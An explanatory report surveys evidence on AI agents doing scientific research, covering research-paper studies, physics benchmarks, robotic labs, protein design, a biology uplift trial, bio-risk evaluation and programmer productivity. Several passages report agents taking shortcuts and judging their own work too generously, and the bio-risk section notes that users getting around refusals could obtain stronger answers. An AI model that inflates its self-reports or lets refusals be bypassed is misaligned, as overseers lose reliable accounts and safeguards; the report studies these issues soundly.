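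In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the study, the team says it plans to repeat shadow evaluations regularly. It intended to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more papers, but does not seem to have published the results yet. For now, *Into the Unknown* is the closest substitute for a follow-up with newer models, although language models graded the work and the agents knew the conditions in advance.

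Some agents have chosen their own research questions, as GPT-6.1 Sol did for the five papers that Fujimura published. Two AI models reviewed the papers. Gemini 4 Argon rated them 4.4 out of 5 for correctness and 3.0 for novelty, and Muse Wonder rated them 3.8 and 2.2. In 19 of 20 reviews, the reviewer judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design.

### Exact calculations in theoretical physics

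Newer models do extremely well when someone else has chosen the question and stated it exactly. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from physicists. A world expert could typically do one in about a day or less without AI, but an expert in a neighbouring field would need much longer.

Most contributors changed the conditions of a calculation they had already published, so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. In one problem, the agent must find a paper about a black string, an elongated object similar to a black hole, then adapt the equations from five dimensions to four and solve them numerically. This took one of the paper's authors about a day.

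The researchers turned nearly every answer into numbers by specifying values for the quantities involved. This avoids having to decide whether two long formulas are equivalent. Each agent attempted the problems once with web search and once without.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
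| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra answered 49 problems correctly at a total cost of $116, or $2.33 per problem attempted. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the experts rechecked, they found that the errors were in their own solutions.

Astra missed only one problem, and every other model missed it too. The agent had to work backwards from a curve to an equation that would produce it, and the wording stretched the meaning of some terms. The researchers kept the problem because physicists often have to make sense of slightly imprecise data. It may be a coincidence that the only problem every model missed was also one of the least exact.

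Chandra and colleagues do not think that a score of 98% makes Astra a physicist. Before any calculation, someone has to construct a theory, ask a worthwhile question about it and turn that question into a calculation. If the calculation is too hard, a good researcher looks for a simpler problem that is still interesting. The researchers have the impression from experience, without measurements, that current agents are poor at this and tend to propose new problems about details that people find dull.

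### Specification, checking and the rival explanations

Three of these studies tested Claude Opus 5.5, so it is the best model for comparing them. It beat the expert solution on 86% of REE's problems and solved 46 of the 50 physics problems, but none of its 15 follow-up papers met the scientists' conditions. Astra solved 49 of the physics problems and also produced no valid follow-up paper. The age of the models therefore cannot explain the difference in results between the tests.

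A more promising explanation is that agents now succeed when the problem is precisely stated and the answer is easy to check. On such tasks, agents can discard their bad attempts, and developers can train models by rewarding correct answers.

OpenAI's mathematics results support this. The model had to find its own approach to each problem, so agents can evidently be original. However, the problems were precisely stated and the proofs could be checked.

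Clearly stated requirements are not always enough for agents to succeed. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents knew every requirement in advance but still failed, because they had to judge for themselves whether they had met the requirements and usually judged too generously. The number of requirements also matters, even when they are all clearly stated.

InnovationEval is a harder case because the goal was simply a higher score. But each attempt required training a model, and random variation in the scores could make a useless method look good. The agents also had to find something new, while established methods were mostly enough in REE. An exact score seems to help most when an attempt takes little compute, the result is reliable and known methods can improve it.

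Small budgets are a weaker explanation. Opus 4.8 left more than half of its credits unspent, and the agents in *Into the Unknown* had no time limit. Among those agents, DeepSeek V4 Pro met 52% of the research conditions in a median of 19.5 hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol met 75% in a median of 2.9 hours. Each agent's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones. However, Sol ran out of money in the shadow evaluation, and a four-hour limit and no web search may have held agents back in NatureBench.

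Better scaffolds have not solved the problem. In ResearchFlow-Eval, adding research skills or a research workflow to GPT-5.5 did not reliably raise its scores. After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the main faults. The two papers were about equally bad, even though OpenClaw crashed 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the other, with the agent losing some of its memory at each restart. Sol had similar trouble in a different scaffold.

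Newer models do better. In the same scaffold, Opus 4.8 met 60% of the research conditions and 65% of the honesty conditions in *Into the Unknown*, while Opus 5.5 met 80% and 90%. The failed shadow evaluations of August 2026 are therefore already a poor guide to what the best agents can do. If this progress continues, the product rule implies that the number of complete papers could rise quickly.

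The best test of the main explanation would change only the precision of the question. None of these studies did that, though two came close. In ResearchFlow-Eval, the general coding agents scored higher overall when they began each stage with the original paper's results from the earlier stages. In InnovationEval, however, Fable 5 still fell short when it was given the whole method. More precise instructions seem to help, but making an experiment work remains difficult.

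AI reviewers may eventually make open-ended work easy to check too. If they can reliably tell good papers from bad ones, developers can use them to train agents, much as they now use tests and proof checkers. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewers agreed with the experts that the papers were not good enough. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so reviewers that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. An easy first test would be to give the same reviewers the two human-written papers and see whether they rate them higher.

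## Physical laboratories and the assessment of misuse risk

Chemists and biologists have to prepare materials, run an experiment and measure the result, which takes longer than checking a calculation. Evidence about AI in physical laboratories is therefore much scarcer than evidence about its work on computers. Most of it comes from demonstrations, in which the AI's share of the work varies a lot. A randomised trial published in 2026 instead tested how much language models help beginners with laboratory work. AI developers and governments need both kinds of evidence to judge whether a model could help someone cause biological harm.

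### Coscientist and Robin

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a chemistry agent from Carnegie Mellon University that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 with tools to search the internet, read technical documentation, run code and control laboratory equipment. The researchers tested it on six kinds of task. One of the more complex was to optimise two standard reactions that chemists use to join molecules. According to ChemistryViews, the agent looked up the reactions on Wikipedia and in research papers, designed a procedure, corrected errors in its code for the robots and carried out the reactions.

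Carnegie Mellon University announced that an AI system had designed, planned and executed a chemistry experiment for the first time. Researchers set the goal and moved the sample plates by hand, while a robot handled the liquids. The reactions were already well known, so the advance was in linking the steps together. Some other tasks involved no experiment. In one test the university describes, the models only had to plan how to make familiar substances such as aspirin and ibuprofen.

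People did all the bench work for Robin. *Model Discovery Agent*, a 2026 paper on a different system, describes Robin as using two agents, Crow and Falcon, to search the literature and a third, Finch, to analyse data. Robin suggested treating dry macular degeneration by helping certain cells behind the retina clear away waste more effectively. It revised its hypotheses as bench results came in, which led it to ripasudil, a glaucoma drug.

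*Robin* (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) calls its approach semi-autonomous, but describes ripasudil as both "a novel treatment" and a promising candidate. Laboratory evidence supports only the second description. A drug that has the desired effect on cells may still not improve patients' sight, and only a clinical trial can show whether it does.

The result also depended on who did the lab work. An experienced scientist can spot a spoiled sample and repeat the measurement, so the agent receives fairly reliable data. Someone without that experience might follow the same suggestions and get nothing useful.

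### A-Lab and the dispute over its materials

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Its robots do far more of the physical work than Coscientist's did. It uses several specialised models and algorithms to make decisions, rather than a single language model directing the whole process.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, screened a database of compounds that calculations predict to be stable, then chose targets whose ingredients were easy to get. Models trained on more than 33,000 published recipes proposed up to five for each target. Robots mixed and heated the powders and measured the products by X-ray diffraction, which identifies a crystal from how it scatters X-rays. If the target made up no more than half of the product, an algorithm used the results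 so far to plan another recipe. People refilled the powders, cleaned sample holders and dealt with hardware faults.

The original abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists soon questioned both the identification of the compounds and their novelty. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) detailed these objections in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and found that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known compounds. Chemistry World reports that they concluded A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

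Much of the dispute concerns how atoms are arranged in a crystal. In an ordered crystal, each element occupies its own positions, while in a disordered one, different elements share positions more or less at random. The database lists every compound as ordered, even if the real material is disordered. A search that starts from the database can therefore present an ordered compound as new when chemists have long known the disordered version. X-ray patterns can also be ambiguous, so automated matching may identify the wrong compound.

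Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, replied early on that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he also conceded a person could do a better X-ray analysis of the samples. In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explain that by "novel" they had meant new to A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and independent reviewers checked this work.

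| | Original paper | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |

The missing target is a compound the team had included in the training data by mistake. For the four inconclusive results, X-rays alone could not show whether A-Lab had made the target or something else.

The correction largely settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour, because it acknowledges that earlier experiments had produced the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. The team still maintains that A-Lab made 36 of them, and it counts a disordered version as a success if the composition and crystal structure are right. The critics could therefore be right about what the powders were even if the team is right that A-Lab made its targets. A-Lab remains good evidence that a robotic laboratory can work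 out how to make a compound without a recipe, but it is poor evidence that the laboratory can discover materials.

The 63% figure also depends on counting compounds instead of attempts. Only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target. A-Lab tried about six recipes per compound. If each recipe had an independent 30% chance of working, A-Lab would have made about 89% of the compounds. It made fewer because some targets were much harder than others, as in tests on computers.

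Recipes based on published work produced 30 of the 36 successes, so the part of the system that learns from failure also contributed less than readers might expect from the word "autonomous". People obtained two more of the compounds by reworking some of the failed samples by hand.

### Proteins designed by language models

In protein design, a laboratory can test hundreds of candidates and count how many work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports laboratory evidence that proteins based on the models' designs bound to all five chosen targets. Many drugs work by binding to a particular protein in the body. The figures below come from *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

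| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| New sequences for the binding parts of six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| New versions of fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The last two rows describe an easier task, because the models were altering proteins that already bound their targets. A 66% rate in those rows means that about a third of the changes destroyed the binding or weakened it too much to detect.

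In the first row, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test, and OpenAI ran the laboratory experiments with the protein company Onava. The 10.9% is therefore the success rate of GPT-6.2 and the biology models together, counting only the designs selected for testing. With 322 designs, the 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 15%.

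凤凰网 compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. The comparison is rough because some targets are much easier to bind than others. OpenAI's newest internal model beat RFdiffusion on MotifBench, a computer-based test, where 43.7% of its designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2, the model behind the laboratory result, scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same test. Designs that pass on a computer may still fail in the laboratory.

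Anthropic had run a similar experiment a few months earlier. According to Adaptyv, the company that tested the proteins, 354 of Claude's 1,320 designs (27%) bound their targets, a count the biologist Claus Wilke relays in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (2026). *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) adds that Claude found binders for 14 of its 15 targets.

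The 27% and the 11% do not establish that Claude is the better designer, because the two models faced different targets. Claude also produced its candidates by running existing specialised models, while GPT-6.2 designed the shapes itself. In addition, Claude had a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long report, that explained how to run a protein-design project. The main run used 12,500 hours on powerful graphics processors, and Horsman guesses that the laboratory tests cost at least another $100,000.

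Horsman thinks the real advance is that people without training in protein design can now direct these specialised tools in ordinary language. That seems right, although the prompt contained a lot of expert knowledge, and professionals did the laboratory work.

A success rate of 11% is quite useful here because the laboratory could identify which designs worked. However, binding is only an early requirement for a drug, and a protein that binds well may still be unsafe or break down too quickly in the body.

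### A randomised trial with beginners

Experts were involved in all of these demonstrations, so the results are weak evidence of what an untrained person could do with the same models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Before being assigned, all participants had four hours of training in how to use language models.

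The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory, and the staff gave them safety training but no technical instruction. They attempted five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, and they ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

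Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
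| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Language models made no significant difference to the main result. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The difference on growing cells came closest to significance (P = 0.059), and participants with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among participants who attended regularly, the difference on that task was significant (P = 0.025).

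Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the group with models succeeded. The models seem to have helped people start and make progress, even though few in either group finished.

#### How much the trial can rule out

The main result is weak evidence that the models had no effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

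Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Language models may have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, but a tenfold improvement looks very unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, which is a reason for some caution.

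The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. These companies might welcome a finding that their models give little help, but advance registration and blind assessment left little room to steer the result.

#### Why good answers did not become finished experiments

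Novices did much better with language models when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several models outscored a control group on seven of eight biology benchmarks. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse.

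Both studies suggest that getting help from a model takes skill. A beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In the laboratory trial, models often gave incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA task, and participants with models requested the correct materials about as often as those without. But participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so practice alone may not be enough.

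Physical skill is another likely obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a hand movement that is hard to describe. During the trial, the opinion of models fell in the group that had them, while the other group increasingly believed that models would have helped.

These results apply to models from mid-2025. Models from late 2026 are much stronger, and people have more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case, since better tools or more skilled users could change it. The trial also did not test autonomous agents, because a person chose and carried out every action.

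### How evaluators judge biological risk

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A typical biology threshold is whether a model could substantially help someone with little training make a biological weapon. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models before release.

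Developers could once use written tests to rule out misuse risk fairly easily, because a model that could not answer an expert's questions about laboratory work was unlikely to be much help to a beginner. This argument failed once models outscored experts on tests such as LAB-Bench. A high score removes the main reason for thinking that a model could not help a beginner, though it does not show that the beginner would succeed in the laboratory.

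In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that the model had done so. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, also without definitive evidence. Such caution is sensible when the possible harm is very large, but it means that a company's classification of a model as "high" risk is not proof that the model can do what the category describes.

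#### What has followed the written tests

Evaluators have turned partly to harder questions and partly to tasks in which a model has to act. SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, tested one of OpenAI's models before release and found that it scored higher than any earlier model on three of four knowledge tests (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It also did well on agentic tasks such as reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein-design software. Unlike written answers, these tasks show that a model can carry out a long piece of computer work, but they do not cover physical laboratory work.

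OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for SecureBio's tests. With the filters on, refusals could have lowered the scores, as they did for GPT-5.2 on LABBench2's cloning tasks. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some of its tests, but scored highly on those they answered. A user who got around the refusals might therefore get far better answers than the overall score suggests, though the refused questions may be harder than the rest.

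Even when a model does try every task, a low score rules out less than it may seem to. Suppose a model fails a task 20 times in a row. If its true chance of success were 14%, it would still do this about 5% of the time, since

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Twenty failures in twenty attempts rule out only success rates above about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. Both figures apply only to the scaffold, budget and prompts that the evaluators used. Someone with a better scaffold might succeed where the evaluators failed, so developers need to put serious effort into elicitation before they rely on a low score.

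One confirmed demonstration shows that something is possible, but only with the people and equipment involved. OpenAI's protein results show that a language model, specialised software and a professional laboratory can together produce proteins that bind. They do not show that an untrained person would succeed one time in nine, because that person would lack the laboratory and might not know which results to trust. Even specialists can disagree about what a machine has made, as the dispute over A-Lab shows.

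Trials with people come closest to measuring the risk the thresholds describe, but they are slow and leave out important obstacles. Hong and colleagues, for example, supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Before their trial, most public studies with people had covered only planning and finding information. The few that involved hands-on work were short or had ten participants or fewer.

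The trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the participants were still at work. At that pace, a developer has to choose the safeguards for a new model before anyone can finish a trial of this length with it.

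## What rising scores and records of use say about the pace

Agents now score much higher on most of these benchmarks than they did when the benchmarks were released. To judge how fast science is being automated, a forecaster needs to know how large the gains are on a common scale and whether they carry over into finished work. The best records of finished work come from software development, which adopted AI tools early and widely.

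### Measuring progress in odds

Percentage points mislead near the ends of the scale. An agent that improves from 1% to 2% has doubled its successes, and one that improves from 98% to 99% has halved its failures, but one that goes from 50% to 51% has barely changed. Odds treat these cases more evenly. If an agent succeeds with probability p, its odds of success are

p ÷ (1 − p),

which is 1 at 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%.

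In a common model of test results, each agent has an ability a, each task has a difficulty d, and the odds of success are e^(a − d). A fixed gain in ability then multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever the agent's starting ability. But the success rate follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises, so steady progress can look like a breakthrough in the middle of the scale and a plateau near the top.

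On the MLE-bench leaderboard kept by Chan and colleagues, the best medal rate among entries not marked for leakage rose from 17.1% in October 2024 to 61.3% in February 2026. The odds of a medal rose 7.7-fold in those 16 months, from 0.206 to 1.584, doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate, agents would have reached about 83% by November 2026, but the best 24-hour result by then was 70.7%, so progress slowed even when measured in odds. One reason may be that the agents with the latest records did not use the strongest models available.

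The table shows the same calculation for seven benchmarks. The latest PaperBench score comes from Chen and colleagues, the BixBench3 score from Edison Scientific, and the Terminal-Bench-Science scores from Snorkel AI.

| Benchmark | Score at launch | Latest score | Months between | Odds multiplied by | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 17.1%, October 2024 | 70.7%, November 2026 | 25 | 11.7 | Some task files leak the answers |
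| ScienceAgentBench | 32.4%, October 2024 | 33.3%, September 2025 | 11 | 1.0 | Best of three attempts at launch, one attempt later |
| BixBench | 17%, March 2025 | 52.2%, February 2026 | 11 | 5.3 | Perhaps 40% of the questions are impossible |
| PaperBench | 21.0%, April 2025 | 33.7%, April 2026 | 12 | 1.9 | A different AI judge and twice the time |
| LABBench2 | 60.9%, 2026 | 86.2%, September 2026 | Under 9 | 4.0 | Tools and format of the later test unknown |
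| BixBench3 | 0.48, August 2026 | 0.523, October 2026 | 2 | 1.2 | An average score, not a share of tasks solved |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 30.0%, August 2026 | 68.1%, September 2026 | 1 | 5.0 | Designers kept tasks that earlier models found hard |

Only PaperBench has a roughly comparable human score, 41.4% on three of its 20 papers. MLE-bench compares agents with old competition entries instead.

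Faulty questions can badly distort the odds. If 40% of BixBench's questions are impossible, the best possible score is 60%, and agents rose from 28% to 87% of that maximum. Their odds of answering a sound question correctly grew about 17 times, rather than the 5.3 times calculated from all the questions. If the best possible score were 65%, the odds would have grown about 12 times.

Mixing easy and hard tasks also hides progress. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success on half the tasks and a 90% chance on the rest, for an average of 50%. If its odds on every task are multiplied by 7.7, its chances rise to 46% and 99%, and the average rises to 72%. The odds based on that average are only 2.6 times what they were. So if the odds are multiplied by 5 on one benchmark and by 2 on another, that does not necessarily mean agents improved faster at the first kind of work.

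Comparing different models' scores on the same tasks avoids some of these problems. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, solved 10.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, and GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, solved 68.1%. The odds of solving a task rose 18-fold in just over three months, although the way designers chose the tasks probably exaggerates the difference.

### Two readings of the gap

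Demonstrations and benchmarks gave such different pictures in 2024 and 2025 that people could draw opposite conclusions about the years ahead. Demonstrations may be an early warning of what will become routine within a year or two, as developers improve the models and scaffolds and costs fall. Or the benchmarks may saturate, with agents reaching top scores but remaining unable to do research on their own, because developers can train models on anything an automatic grader can score.

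Kapoor and colleagues value one-off trials because a capability that appears only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread. They also note that leading platforms for running benchmarks, such as Harbor, are also platforms for training models. In their earlier work, agents' average accuracy had improved much faster than their reliability.

The early-warning reading predicted that the isolated successes of 2024 and 2025 would recur often and with little effort by 2026. This happened in mathematics, where OpenAI released ten results in August 2026 and results on 372 problems in October, most of them from a single prompt.

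The prediction was also fairly accurate for machine-learning papers. In 2025, Sakana AI's team filtered 37 write-ups to find three worth submitting, while in 2026 Fujimura's ordinary coding agent completed a paper in all five of its runs. It is less clear whether those papers are good enough to publish.

Physical laboratories have changed more slowly. Coscientist carried out its reactions in 2023, but people did the bench work for Robin in 2025, and OpenAI's protein designs still needed a professional laboratory in 2026. Treating benchmarks and demonstrations as early warnings has so far worked best where a computer can both run the experiment and check the result.

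The saturation reading predicted that agents with high scores would still fail at whole projects, and that also happened. In August 2026, experts rejected both papers in the main shadow evaluations, and later that year none of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* met all of the scientists' conditions.

However, the model in those two shadow evaluations was Opus 4.8, which solved only about a tenth of Terminal-Bench-Science. Its failure therefore does not show that a model can master the hardest scientific benchmarks and still be unable to do research.

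Opus 5.5 solved 63.3% of Terminal-Bench-Science, so its odds of solving a task were about 15 times those of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In *Into the Unknown*, the share of research conditions met rose from 60.2% for Opus 4.8 to 80.0% for Opus 5.5, which multiplies the odds by 2.6. The two multipliers are not strictly comparable, because the tests contain different mixtures of easy and hard requirements, but they suggest that gains on precisely stated tasks carried over only partly to open-ended work.

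#### When a benchmark becomes too easy

Scores usually drop when a new benchmark replaces an old one, which might seem to support the saturation reading. Laurent and colleagues released LABBench2 after models had nearly saturated parts of LAB-Bench. Anthropic built BioMysteryBench because it thought existing tests, including BixBench, did not quite measure whether a model could find creative solutions to messy research problems.

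Terminal-Bench's designers have made this series of computer-work tests harder, so lower scores on newer versions don't show that agents have become worse. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 82.7% for GPT-5.5 on version 2.0. Snorkel AI lists top scores of 42.7% on version 3.0, for Claude Opus 5, and 64.8% on version 4.0, for Opus 5.5.

The saturation reading is also compatible with fast progress on the replacement benchmarks. These usually consist of tasks that are specified in advance and can be graded automatically, so agents could saturate many of them in a row and still choose poor research questions. Progress on the replacements is also not always fast. On BixBench3, the top score rose by only about four points in two months, to 0.523 for Gemini 4 Argon, at an average cost of $59.

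### What forecasters expected

Before the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy. The respondents knew the details of the scaffold but not the research questions. They had little confidence in their answers, which also varied widely.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Would a paper earn a weak accept or better? | Median 30% | The experts rejected both |
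| Would the agents produce minor findings of interest? | Median 60% | Yes |
| Would the agents get stuck on errors they could not resolve? | 9 of 11 said yes | No, apart from one scaffold bug that people fixed |
| Would the agents take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid? | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| Would the agents select results to make them look better? | 7 of 11 said yes | The team found no significant sign of it |

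Two rejections are weak evidence about whether 30% was a good forecast. If each paper had an independent 30% chance of acceptance, both would be rejected 49% of the time. If the chance were 5%, both would be rejected 90% of the time, so the outcome favours a 5% forecast over a 30% one by less than two to one.

Nine of the 11 people who answered expected the agents to fail at engineering work that they then did well, while nearly everyone correctly predicted the agents' shortcuts. Even specialists can evidently underestimate how fast agents improve at technical work, though they may be better at spotting weaknesses in judgement.

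A much larger survey asked about longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026 from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). One question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as human labour.

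The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

These dates are a poor guide to when AI will automate particular kinds of research. A system could transform mathematics or data analysis long before it beats professionals in every office job. The panel also answered before the release of GPT-6 Astra and October's mathematics results.

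The survey's short-term forecast can already be checked against a new result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete with 80% success, judged by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was about five sixths of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year, and METR reported it less than three weeks after the survey opened.

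That is a reason to suspect that the experts' other short-term forecasts were too slow. They gave even odds that a model would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, while superforecasters put that date at 2028. The experience with the three-hour mark is much weaker evidence about AGI, which requires success in many occupations besides programming.

### Two studies of programmers

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer within a year. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

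Active developers' average monthly pull requests slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46% at the April 2026 level of use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as use increased.

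The exact size of the increase is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, with weak statistical support, although He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Staff do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

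The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry. AI adoption there raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but the 12% increase in older ones was not statistically significant. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code grew from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7.

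In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers across many employers and projects on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched each AI user with a similar developer who had been active a year earlier, and measured the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

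| Stage of the work | Output after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. These figures slightly overstate the gap because the 30% excludes agents that work alone, which could not publish releases themselves. For the other two generations of agents, commits rose by about 145%. The estimates also cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, and releases increased gradually, so some of the benefit may arrive later.

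The two studies differ on why the gains grew. He and colleagues found that output rose with each developer's accumulated use, but could not separate this effect from that of better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect on early users of Claude Code levelled off and then jumped after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests the model mattered more than practice. If so, existing users could benefit from a new model within weeks. Companies will need months, as this one did, if accumulated use matters more.

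### From more output to more results

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links. Each stage needs both human effort and material from the previous stage, and neither substitutes well for the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all.

A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let X be the amount of code that reaches reviewers and H the effort they put in, both relative to the level before AI. If the two matter equally, which is an assumption for this example, the reviewed output is

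(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If code grows by a factor of 2.8 and reviewing effort stays the same, output grows by a factor of 1.24. Unlimited code would raise that factor only to 1.26. If code grows by a factor of 2.8 and reviewing effort doubles, output grows by a factor of 2.3. Once code has grown that much, better code-writing agents would add almost nothing if reviewing effort stayed the same, while a reliable automatic reviewer could add a great deal.

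The company that He and colleagues studied turned to automatic review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But this measure doesn't capture problems that take longer to appear, such as code that becomes difficult to maintain.

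AI research is partly software work, where the same pressure is visible. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with such signs. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had AI agents. Some of the difference therefore reflects which contributors use agents most, not just how review changed after they started using them.

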